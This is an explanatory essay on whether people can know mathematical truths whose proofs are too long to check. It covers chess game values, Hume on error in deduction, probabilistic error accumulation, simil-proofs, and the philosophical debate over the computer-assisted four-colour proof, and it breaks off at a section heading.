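# Can humans know truths they cannot check step by step?

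## What is the problem with truths that nobody can check step by step?

Some truths follow from rules that people understand completely, but in too many steps for anyone to go through. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and no person has read it. Most chess players would say that someone who starts a queen ahead can force a win, though nobody has worked through the lines of play that would prove it.

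The problem comes from a natural picture of mathematical knowledge, in which a person comes to know a theorem by going through its proof and seeing that it is right. This requires step-by-step checking, which means going through every inference or calculation that supports a claim and seeing that each is correct. A person can do this only if the steps are surveyable, meaning short and clear enough to go through from beginning to end. Seventeen million lines are not surveyable, and neither is the full set of possible chess games.

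### Why every chess position has a value

Chess is the easier example to state exactly. The game value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether this value could be defined without a psychological notion like the "perfect player" (paper translated in Schwalbe and Walker, 1997, *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*). It can be, and the usual modern argument starts at the end of the game and works backwards.

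In a tiny example game, White moves once, Black replies once, and the game ends. A White win scores +1, a draw 0 and a Black win −1.

| White's move | Result if Black replies left | Result if Black replies right | Value after White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If White plays A, Black will reply right, because a draw is better for Black than a loss. So A is worth 0 to White. If White plays B, Black replies right and wins, so B is worth −1. White therefore plays A, and the game is a draw. In symbols, the value is max(min(+1, 0), min(+1, −1)) = max(0, −1) = 0. Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. White would win after either move if Black blundered, but blunders don't affect the game value.

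It extends to the whole of chess if a "position" includes more than the pieces on the board. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the American engineer Claude Shannon (1950) listed what else it needs: whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, the last move, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The count is needed because the game is a draw after fifty moves without either. Only thirty pieces can be captured, and each of the sixteen pawns can move at most six times, so every game must end.

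Now suppose that some position had no value. If every position one move later had a value, the player to move could pick the best of them, and the original position would have a value too. So at least one of the positions one move later has no value either. Because play always ends, repeating this argument would eventually lead to a finished game with no value. But the rules of chess fix the result of every finished game, so every position has a value, including the opening one. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) states this result for chess (either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw) and extends it to all two-player games with complete information, alternating moves and a finite number of stages.

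Schwalbe and Walker found that Zermelo never used the backward argument that textbooks often credit to him. He allowed endless games, counted them as draws, and reasoned about sets of possible continuations. The first proof by backward induction seems to be John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, from 1944. Zermelo did settle his own question by showing that the value of a position depends on the rules and not on anything about the players.

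Which of the three results holds for the opening position is another matter. Shannon described the theorem as "of the nature of an existence theorem": there is an answer, and the proof gives no hint of what it is. In principle a machine could find out by running the backward procedure on the complete game. Shannon worked out the cost. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of forty moves gives (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. At one line per microsecond, Shannon wrote, a machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (That was generous to the machine. The division actually comes to about 10¹⁰⁶.)

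Many lines of play pass through the same positions, so evaluating each position once would take less computation than following every line. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. A billion machines that each settled a billion positions a second would still need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, some twenty million times the age of the universe. A few games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, simple binary arithmetic gives the value of any position. Nobody has found a formula like that for chess, and Shannon thought the rules were too arbitrary for anyone to find one.

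### Knowing the rules and knowing what follows from them

In *Belief and Incompleteness*, the computer scientist Kurt Konolige imagined two artificial agents about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second says it does. The first points out that the second must then also know whether White can force a win from the start. The second thinks about this and agrees, so they conclude that there is no reason to play.

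Something has gone wrong, and it takes a moment to see where. The full paper, which forms an appendix to a technical report by Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Chess is finite, so its rules determine a complete, finite tree of possible games.
2. Whether White has a winning strategy is a property of that tree.
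3. So the answer follows from the rules in a finite number of simple steps.
4. An agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.
5. So an agent that knows the rules knows whether White has a winning strategy.

Lines 1 to 3 are correct, but line 4 is a mistake. The same mistake follows from a standard way of modelling knowledge in logic, in which an agent knows a claim if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Anything that follows from the rules of chess is true in every situation where the rules hold, so an agent who knows the rules also knows everything that follows from them. Line 4 would be true of the two "mental giants" Shannon described, who sit down and survey the pieces for a moment before either one of them resigns or they agree to a draw.

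Konolige argued that each inference is almost trivial (anyone can see whether a move is legal), but that there are too many for any agent to make. Konolige called this resource-limited incompleteness. It differs from two more familiar ways of missing a conclusion. One is lacking a rule: a student trying to solve x + a = b may have plenty of time but never have learned that one may subtract the same quantity from both sides. The other is wrongly setting aside a relevant fact as irrelevant, which can happen even to someone who has the rules, the time and all the relevant facts. Konolige proposed modelling an agent as a set of basic beliefs plus a set of deduction rules that need not be complete, and counting as its beliefs only what those rules actually derive.

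Teaching can fix a student's ignorance, and a reminder can help someone who overlooked a fact. Neither helps settle whether a player can force a win from the opening position of chess, because a beginner who has learned the moves already has every premise and rule of inference that the answer requires. So does a world champion, but neither player can carry out all the steps. Mathematics has the same gap on a larger scale. For about a century, mathematicians worked from agreed axioms without knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis followed from them.

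### What counts as knowing

On the traditional account, a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and they have a justification for believing it, meaning something that makes the belief reasonable rather than a lucky guess. Many philosophers still regard all three conditions as necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* explains that most no longer regard them as sufficient, because of counterexamples named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. In a mathematical example, a careful student adds a long column of figures twice and makes the same two mistakes each time, but the mistakes happen to cancel out. The total is right and the student has good reason to believe it, but it would be odd to say that the student knows it.

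A justification is empirical (or a posteriori) if it rests on observing how the world happens to be, and a priori if it does not. *A priori* (Moser, 2011) gives the textbook division, with the truths of mathematics on the a priori side and those of natural science on the empirical side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a priori knowledge is not based on perception, introspection, memory or testimony, and seems to come from reason alone or from understanding the claim.

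Testimony is someone else's word, taken as a reason to believe. People learn much of what they know this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that epistemologists ask whether such beliefs are justified, whether they are rational, and whether they count as knowledge, as they do with any other belief. Two people can therefore have different grounds for believing the same theorem. Someone who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has an a priori justification, while someone who remembers the result from a textbook has testimony.

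The encyclopedia entry *Knowledge, A Priori* lists the empirical grounds that philosophers have proposed for believing mathematics: counting objects, reading a textbook, consulting a mathematician and relying on computer results. It notes that each is fallible. For most theorems, somebody has a justification of their own that is better than any of these. But if a machine has checked a proof that no person has followed, even the leading expert seems to have only computer results and the word of colleagues. Either mathematical knowledge can be empirical, or the list classifies the sources wrongly, or nobody knows the theorem yet.

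The kind of proof also matters. In a formal proof, every step follows a stated rule and can be checked mechanically. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. An informal proof, the kind found in journals and lectures, is written in prose and symbols for readers trained to fill in what the author leaves out. Mathematicians have sometimes explained informal proofs in terms of formal ones. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's 1986 definition, on which a proof is rigorous if it is, or could be, written out as a sequence of inferences by stated rules from the standard axioms of set theory. Hamami objects that this standard is too strict, since ordinary proofs look very little like formal ones. How strict it is depends largely on what "could be" means. Almost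 no published proof is written as such a sequence, and readers usually cannot tell by looking whether it could be.

### True, known, checkable, understood

People easily confuse a claim being true with someone knowing it, being able to check it, or understanding why it holds. From the opening position in chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or neither can. Exactly one of these is true, though nobody knows which, and it was true before anyone asked. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* takes the same view of mathematics in general: 3 < 5 is true because of how the two numbers are related, and we need a proof only when someone asks why we should believe it.

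Being able to check a claim is also different from knowing it. Nobody knows the product of two particular twenty-digit numbers that no one has ever multiplied, though anyone could check it in an hour. Most people who know that π is irrational could not follow a proof of it.

People can also have good reasons to believe a claim long before anyone proves it. The *Scientific American* essay, written before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, observed that most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had good reasons to, which guided what they worked on and funded. It is harder to say whether those reasons amounted to knowledge, and most mathematicians would have said they did not.

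Someone can confirm every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. The same essay reports a slogan that sums up the views of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, "Proof = explanation + guarantee", but it is possible to have either one without the other. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks on that proof establish the statement but do not explain the proof.

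### Who or what has followed the steps

"Nobody can check it" is a loose description, and it covers situations that call for different kinds of trust.

Often somebody else has followed the steps, as is normal when people rely on a theorem from outside their own specialty. The doubts that arise are about people, such as whether the author was careful and whether the referee really read the proof. The written proof may also leave out some steps. Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and reports in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that authors often leave gaps on purpose.

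Sometimes only a machine has followed the steps. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported that two independently written checkers had accepted the Lean proof, while the account he was preparing for human readers was still an unfinished draft. An older example is the chess tablebase, a database that gives the exact game value of every position with a small number of pieces. Computers have built complete tablebases for up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate, as in the tiny game above, and no player has retraced those calculations. Here the doubts are about the software and hardware, and about whether the machine solved the problem people intended. Mathematicians may eventually write out and read steps that at first only a computer had processed.

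Sometimes no person or computer has followed the steps. In chess, for example, none has worked through the lines of play that would show a win for the side with an extra queen. The rules determine those lines, but no finished calculation exists, so there is none that could contain an error and no report of one that a chess player could trust. Shannon called a position with an extra queen an "easy win" in practical play. He also thought that the general principles behind such judgments were drawn from a great many games, had only "a kind of statistical validity", and probably all had counterexamples.

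## Does anyone check every step of an ordinary proof?

Mathematicians were writing proofs too long to hold in mind centuries before they had computers. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written around 1628, the French philosopher René Descartes allowed only two routes to certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. Intuition, for him, meant grasping something so clearly that no doubt remains, such as that a triangle has three sides. Deduction uses a series of clear steps to connect a remote conclusion to things already known.

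Deduction takes time, unlike intuition, which happens all at once. By the end of a long deduction, the thinker only remembers having seen the early steps. Descartes concluded that deduction gets its certainty from memory, which he considered weak.

Descartes gave his remedy in Rules VII and XI. Suppose someone has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. They still can't see how A relates to E unless they remember all four relations. He advised running through the four repeatedly, until the thinker passes from first to last so quickly that they hardly use memory and seem to see the whole chain at once.

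This works for four relations, and it is roughly how people come to find a short proof obvious, but it can't work for 10,000 steps. At one step a second, a single run takes nearly three hours, and by the end the reader is still relying on memory for the beginning. Practice helps, but the version people learn to run through quickly is usually a summary, which leaves out the details where a mistake might be. Descartes warned that the least oversight breaks the chain and destroys all the certainty of the conclusion.

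He also saw that some questions involve more items than anyone could examine in a lifetime. He advised sorting the items into classes, since it may then be enough to look at one class, or one member of each. Mathematicians do this whenever they split a proof into cases, but they must be sure the cases cover everything. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. Hamami, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, traces the mistake to one subtle subcase that Kempe had left out.

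### Hume's two arguments

Descartes thought that people could forget or skip steps, but that they could not get a deduction wrong if they actually made it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued instead, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that people can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics. He thought anyone who reaches a result should therefore lower their confidence in it according to how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, and concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume observed that no mathematician fully trusts a proof on first finding it. Their confidence grows each time they reread it, grows more when friends approve, and is highest when all scholars accept it.

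He applied the same reasoning to a long column of figures. Nobody would claim more than a high probability for the total. But we add up the column by adding two numbers at a time, and if each of these additions were certain, the total would be too. So even the single additions must fall slightly short of certainty.

Hume then argued that my estimate of my own reliability is also fallible, so I should correct for the chance that it is wrong, then correct that correction, and so on forever. Each correction weakens the original belief until nothing is left of it. This regress is the famous part of Hume's section, but De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, treats it as a corollary of the opening argument about deduction, which she finds much more interesting.

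Hume's opening argument holds, but his regress does not. A finite quantity can be reduced infinitely many times without vanishing if the reductions shrink fast enough, though Hume wrote that it could not. For example, 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999, continued forever, comes to about 0.989. A worse problem is that doubting an estimate need not lower it. Suppose a mathematician estimates that 90% of her proofs are correct, then admits that the true figure could equally well be 85% or 95%. The average is still 90%, so she should still be 90% confident in her next proof.

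Hume didn't think anyone actually accepted the regress. He wrote that people can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and that after one or two rounds of self-doubt the effort becomes too unnatural to affect what they believe. He took this as evidence that belief is closer to feeling than to reasoning. But if the regress is simply a bad argument, people can reasonably keep their beliefs without relying on human nature to override it.

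### How small errors add up

What remains of Hume's argument is a serious problem for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, and each is right with probability 0.9999, independently of the rest. Then all of them are right with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. In general, if each step independently has probability ε of being wrong, all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) for small ε.

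| Chance of error per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | 10,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2020) describes a problem for the view that an informal proof is correct only if a formal one exists. He remarks that, on this view, it is hard to see how anyone can do mathematics reliably. Even a simple result in number theory can take thousands of inferences when written out in axiomatic set theory, and one wrong inference spoils a formal proof. A journal article leaves out most of those inferences, so its readers have even less to check. It also relies on earlier papers, which may contain mistakes.

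### Why mathematics does better than this

The figure of 0.37 is the probability that the proof contains no mistake, not that the theorem is true. Many mistakes are easy to repair. A paper can still establish its main result if one lemma (a smaller result proved along the way) is misstated but can be fixed. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the essayist Gwern has the impression that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims.

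Other people also read the proof. At one error per 10,000 steps, a 10,000-step proof contains one mistake on average. If three readers each independently have a 90% chance of catching any given mistake, one mistake in a thousand gets past all three. Once the author fixes the mistakes they find, the chance of a flawless proof rises from about 37% to about 99.9%.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that readers miss mistakes independently of one another. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli (2020) calls this assumption far-fetched in practice. Experts in a field have the same training and trust the same earlier results, so they may miss the same mistakes. If one mistake in fifty is of a kind that everybody in the field overlooks, no number of readers from that field can raise the figure above 0.98.

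Reaching the result by a different route helps more. In Avigad's example, a result can be obtained in three independent ways, each with a 25% chance of failure, so all three fail only one time in 64. Mathematicians have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave on division. Hume noticed something similar among merchants, who relied on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill.

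A single proof can contain several routes to the same conclusion. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that most proofs are networks, in which later steps refer back to the same claims from different places. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of twenty steps fails 18% of the time, but two independent ten-step routes both fail less than 1% of the time.

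Viteri and DeDeo turned 48 computer-assisted proofs into networks of claims and simulated a reader whose confidence spreads along the links in both directions, since a plausible conclusion also makes the steps leading to it more credible. At an error rate of 1% per link, the simulated reader usually ended up more than 99% confident of the theorem, and so more confident of it than of any single link. The model describes how people become convinced, which can also happen with false claims. Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics laid out like a geometry book, scored about 91%, close to the 94% for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a proof with a logical error might produce the same sharp rise in confidence, and that testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs for comparison.

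Mathematicians also write in ways that make mistakes easier to see. Avigad describes how they break a proof into lemmas that readers can check separately, so that an error in one often leaves the others standing. They tend to state each lemma as generally as they can, which makes it riskier and so easier to refute. They also test claims against a stock of awkward examples. For instance, the rule (ab)² = a²b² holds for ordinary numbers but fails when a means swapping the first two cards in a row of three and b means swapping the last two. Making either swap twice changes nothing, so a²b² leaves the row as it was, but doing a, b, a, b in turn changes the order from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 1, 2. If a proof wrongly relies on this rule, an algebraist who knows the example will spot the bad step at once, without having checked the steps before it.

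Avigad presents these observations as a defence of the formal standard, arguing that people can reliably tell that a formal proof exists without seeing it. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replied that critics of the standard can accept all of these observations. Whether or not they support the standard, the observations explain how mathematicians manage without checking every step.

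There is some direct evidence that mathematicians can get by without checking every step. Hamami notes that attempts to translate published proofs into formal ones have nearly always succeeded. But these attempts were mostly on famous theorems, whose proofs many people had already read, so their success is weaker evidence about a paper that only its author and one referee have read.

### Relying on memory and on other people

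If readers depend on their memories, their notes and each other, it is less clear that mathematical knowledge is a priori. The American philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that it can be. He distinguished what justifies a belief from what makes it possible to have the justification. For example, a reader must be awake to follow a proof, but being awake is not one of the proof's premises. Burge thought the same was true of memory. A reader on page 40 who uses a lemma from page 3 relies on the lemma's proof, which memory has preserved, and not on the fact that they remember proving it. If memory did count as evidence, almost no reasoning would be a priori, because even a short proof requires the reader to remember earlier steps. De Toffoli suggests that written notes can play the same role, as an extension of memory that people with better memories wouldn't need.

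Burge extended the argument to testimony. On his view, people are entitled to accept what they understand someone to be telling them, unless they have a stronger reason not to. They have to see or hear the message, but this gives them access to the claim and is not their evidence for it. So if a teacher has proved a theorem and tells it to a student, the student can know it a priori too, with a justification that partly consists of a proof the student has never seen.

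Descartes would have objected to this. He wrote that someone who had memorised every proof ever given but couldn't solve problems would have historical knowledge but would not be a mathematician. The more common objection is that trusting people depends on empirical facts, such as whether the teacher really said those words and whether she is honest and competent. Burge could answer that such facts matter only when something raises a doubt, so a student with no reason for doubt needn't gather evidence that the teacher is reliable.

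That is plausible for a classroom, but much less so for a new proof of a famous conjecture. Mathematicians know that many such claims fail, so they want to know who has read the proof, how closely, and how long ago. The answers are evidence from experience, and Hume described growing confidence in a proof this way, as "the addition of new probabilities". A reader may therefore have an a priori justification for the parts they have worked through and an empirical one for the parts they take from colleagues.

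Sometimes nobody has worked through all the parts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that reported the lifetimes of certain short-lived particles. No single author had the time or expertise to do the whole experiment, so none could vouch for the result without trusting the others. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this: either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows something that none of its members knows.

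The proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of the algebra of symmetry) is so long that it takes many people to check it. De Toffoli therefore requires only that a proof be shareable, meaning that suitably trained people could grasp it, each taking a part if necessary.

### Justified by a proof that wasn't one

De Toffoli argues that someone can have first-hand justification for a theorem without a genuine proof, because even careful experts can't always tell a proof from a failed one. Philosophers have often assumed otherwise. In 1910 the German mathematician Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, and others used the lemma to prove many further results. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos first proved the lemma in 1957. If justification required a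 genuine proof, Dehn would have been no more justified in believing the lemma in 1910 than someone who had guessed it.

De Toffoli's alternative is the simil-proof, an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts. It must be shareable and meet the standards of the field, and someone must have checked its parts and accepted it. Having a first-hand justification means having such an argument and being able to explain and defend it. Dehn had one, so he was justified until Kneser found the gap. But he seems not to have known the lemma, even though it is true. He was like the student who gets the right total because two mistakes cancel out.

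A simil-proof can also support something false. De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, describes how the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was wrong. On her account, he had been justified in believing it. Some will prefer a stricter rule for mathematics, on which only a correct proof justifies belief. That rule has the odd result that two mathematicians could take equal care and satisfy equally demanding referees, yet only one would be justified, because the other's argument had a gap that nobody alive could see.

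De Toffoli does not say that any reliable source is enough. She imagines a mathematician called Gianna, whose mathematical beliefs are almost always true but come from a process that neither she nor anyone else can inspect. Her record may be better than everybody else's, and it may even justify believing her. But when she is wrong, nobody can find the mistake, whereas Kneser could find Dehn's because it was in the written proof.

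### Why mathematicians ask for more than reliability

Hamami reaches a similar conclusion by comparing proofs with other methods. Some mathematicians have argued that computer experiments can be more trustworthy than a very long proof that only a few experts have read, and that insisting on proof is therefore just a prejudice. Hamami agrees that proof has no advantage in reliability as such. More readers can make a proof more reliable, just as more computing can make a numerical search or a randomized test more reliable.

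His example is a formula for π:

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

In the 1990s, a computer search for numerical relations between known constants turned up a formula for pi. Its first three terms give 3.14159. Calculating more digits makes it less and less likely that the match is a coincidence, but no finite number of digits rules that out. Soon afterwards, mathematicians found a proof that needs only undergraduate calculus. If the proof had contained a slip, a competent reader could have found and repaired it, and the repaired proof would have ruled out coincidence.

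Hamami calls this finite convergence. As long as a proof's mistakes can be repaired, competent people will reach a correct version after finitely many rounds of checking and correction, whereas a numerical method never gives a guarantee, however long it runs. The argument depends heavily on how Hamami defines competence, since he counts people as competent only if they would eventually get the checking right. He also accepts that they can't be sure when they have fixed the last mistake. At any given time, then, confidence in a long proof still rests on how many people have examined it and how well such proofs have held up. Finite convergence gives mathematicians a good reason to keep asking for proofs, but they can't use it to determine which of their current proofs are correct.

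Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, shows how mathematicians correct errors in a proof. Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague and one of the referees, was checking only the part of the manuscript that the journal had assigned to him when he asked about a passage he couldn't follow. Wiles's explanation didn't satisfy him, and as Katz kept asking, Wiles realised that the argument had a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, working with his former student Richard Taylor.

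## Does a computation too long to survey give mathematical knowledge?

Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof because he could ask about any passage he didn't follow. Referees could not check the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976 this way, because a computer had done part of the work and that part was far too long for anyone to read.

The problem dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough. As Thomas states it in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, the exact theorem is that four colours are enough for any map of connected countries in the plane, if countries that share a stretch of border, and not just a point, must get different colours.

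### How the proof works

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some map needs five colours, then there is a smallest such map, and four colours are enough for every map with fewer countries. This smallest map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that country into one of its neighbours would give a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three of those colours, so it can take the fourth. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours.

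The proof also needs an unavoidable set, a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one. If every arrangement on the list is reducible, the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain an arrangement it can't contain, so no such map exists.

The list in Kempe's failed proof of 1879 consisted of single countries with five or fewer neighbours. To see why this list is unavoidable, we can assume that no more than three countries meet at any point, count the sea as a country, and give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. Euler's polyhedron formula implies that the charges always add up to 12. (On the surface of a cube, for example, each of the six faces has four neighbours and so a charge of 2.) Countries with six or more neighbours have zero or negative charge, so at least one country must have five or fewer. Kempe's mistake was in the other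 half of the argument, where he tried to show that a country with five neighbours is reducible.

Appel and Haken replaced that one case with many larger ones. They used Heinrich Heesch's discharging method, which moves charge between nearby countries according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some country still has positive charge, and working out what its surroundings can look like produces a new unavoidable list. Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993) puts the length of the list at 1,478 arrangements. Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) gives 1,936, which was the count before Appel and Haken found that they could drop some.

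The computer had to show that every arrangement on the list is reducible. Each arrangement has a ring of countries around it, and the program went through the colourings of that ring, trying to extend each one inwards, if necessary after swapping some colours outside. According to Womack, a ring of 13 countries has 66,430 colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291, counting colourings that differ only in which colour is which as the same. One arrangement with a 14-country ring took about ten minutes, and the whole list took more than 1,200 hours on an IBM 370-168.

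People did the rest by hand, going through about ten thousand neighbourhoods of positively charged countries. Paulson notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and that nobody seemed bothered about mistakes there. But in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) repeat Appel's recollection of a talk on the proof at Berkeley where some listeners were bothered. Those under forty would not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations could be correct, while those over forty objected to the use of a computer. The younger listeners had some reason for doubt, since an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a mistake in the hand-checked part in the 1980s. Appel and Haken showed that it did not invalidate the result.

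### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had made mathematics partly an experimental science. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A mathematical proof convinces mathematicians, they can survey it, and it is possible to write it out as a formal proof.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing, and a formal version presumably exists, but nobody can survey the part that the computer did.
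3. Mathematicians therefore accept that part because a machine printed a favourable result, and they trust the machine because of what they know about its hardware and its program.
4. That knowledge is empirical, so the computer run is a kind of experiment.
5. So people know the four-colour theorem only empirically, and anyone who calls it a theorem has changed the concept of proof.

Tymoczko mostly used "survey" to mean reading the proof through within a human lifetime. Secco and Pereira complain that he sometimes used it to mean taking the proof in at a glance, and they borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if we can check each step, and globally surveyable if we can see why the steps, if correct, would establish the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, because anyone who follows the argument about the smallest map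 can see why it would be enough to show that everything on the list is reducible.

Tymoczko illustrated the third step with a story about Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, but sometimes he writes only that the proof is too long and that he has verified it. Other Martians reconstruct some of these results, and they grow to trust him so much that they put "Simon says" in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was much the same kind of justification. If people accept it from a computer and not from Simon, they must have evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence can't be a proof they have surveyed.

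He also imagined a supercomputer deriving a contradiction from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic, in a proof too long for anyone to follow. Would mathematicians give up arithmetic? Womack answers that they would be extremely sceptical of a handwritten proof of the same contradiction. That seems right, so the example mostly shows how firmly people believe in arithmetic.

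### Two replies, from opposite directions

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. People want to be able to survey proofs so that they can check them. But a correct proof that is too complicated for most readers is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that is too long for anyone to survey. Mathematicians had already added paper, log tables and calculators to their means of checking, and Teller thought computers were one more addition. Womack supports this by pointing out that, on Tymoczko's view, an argument might count as a proof if people could get through it in just under sixty years, but not if it took slightly longer.

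Teller was right about the concept of proof, so the second half of step 5 fails. But nobody knows a theorem merely because a proof of it exists. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem existed, in whatever sense mathematical objects exist, long before Wiles found one. So the first half of step 5, that people know the four-colour theorem only empirically, could still be true. According to Secco and Pereira, the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz took this position, agreeing that the knowledge is a posteriori but denying that it must be less secure, since a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

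Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the computer run was empirical and denied that this was anything new. They took one of Tymoczko's own examples of a proof that people know a priori, the trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 that everyone credits to Gauss. Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on up to 50 with 51. Each pair adds up to 101 and there are 50 pairs, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Womack lists four things that Detlefsen and Luker thought a person must be sure of to accept this total:

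- the method of calculation is sound;
- the instructions being followed really are instructions for that method;
- whoever or whatever did the calculation followed them correctly;
- the reported answer is the one that the calculation produced.

The last two are facts about a particular event, whether it takes place in someone's head or in an IBM mainframe. Margarita Levin made a related point in 1981 by imagining the whole population of China doing the four-colour calculations by hand, which nobody could survey either. If Tymoczko would accept the result, he was not really objecting to unsurveyable calculation. If he would reject it, the problem had nothing to do with computers, and the same objection applied to a number of older proofs.

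This reply answers the claim that computers changed everything, but if the four conditions make the four-colour theorem empirical, they also make it empirical that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and hardly any a priori knowledge is left. Burge's distinction between what justifies a belief and what merely makes the justification possible offers a way to avoid this. A person adding up the pairs must concentrate, but "I was concentrating" is not a premise of the sum. The question is whether the computer's running correctly is a background condition of this kind or part of the evidence.

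### Kripke's prime number

In lectures given six years before the four-colour proof and later published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke described someone who learns from a computer that a number is prime, when nobody has done the calculation by hand. Kripke thought that people who believe the result do so on the basis of the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so their evidence is a posteriori. But somebody could do the calculation and come to know the same thing a priori. He concluded that even if people can know a truth a priori, they don't have to know it that way.

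Paulson gives a good example, though he doesn't mention Kripke. The largest known prime in June 2023 was 2^82,589,933 − 1, which has 24,862,048 digits. Claiming that this number is prime is essentially the same as claiming that 2 is prime, except that the proof is much longer.

Kripke's distinction answers a common objection to Tymoczko. The five-colour theorem, which says that five colours are enough for any map, has a short proof that anybody can survey. Womack finds it odd to call this theorem a priori and the four-colour theorem empirical, when both concern the same feature of maps. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people learn them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. But the oddity disappears if "a priori" describes how a particular person knows something, because a being with enough time could then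 know the four-colour theorem a priori while everyone on Earth knew it empirically.

Kripke did not show that people who trust computers reason from the laws of physics. Most of them know very little about how the hardware works. The philosopher Michael Resnik doubted that anyone involved in the four-colour proof knew all the mathematics, electronics, chemistry and physics needed to explain fully why the computation was reliable. They simply trusted it, much as people trust their memories.

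### Burge on computers

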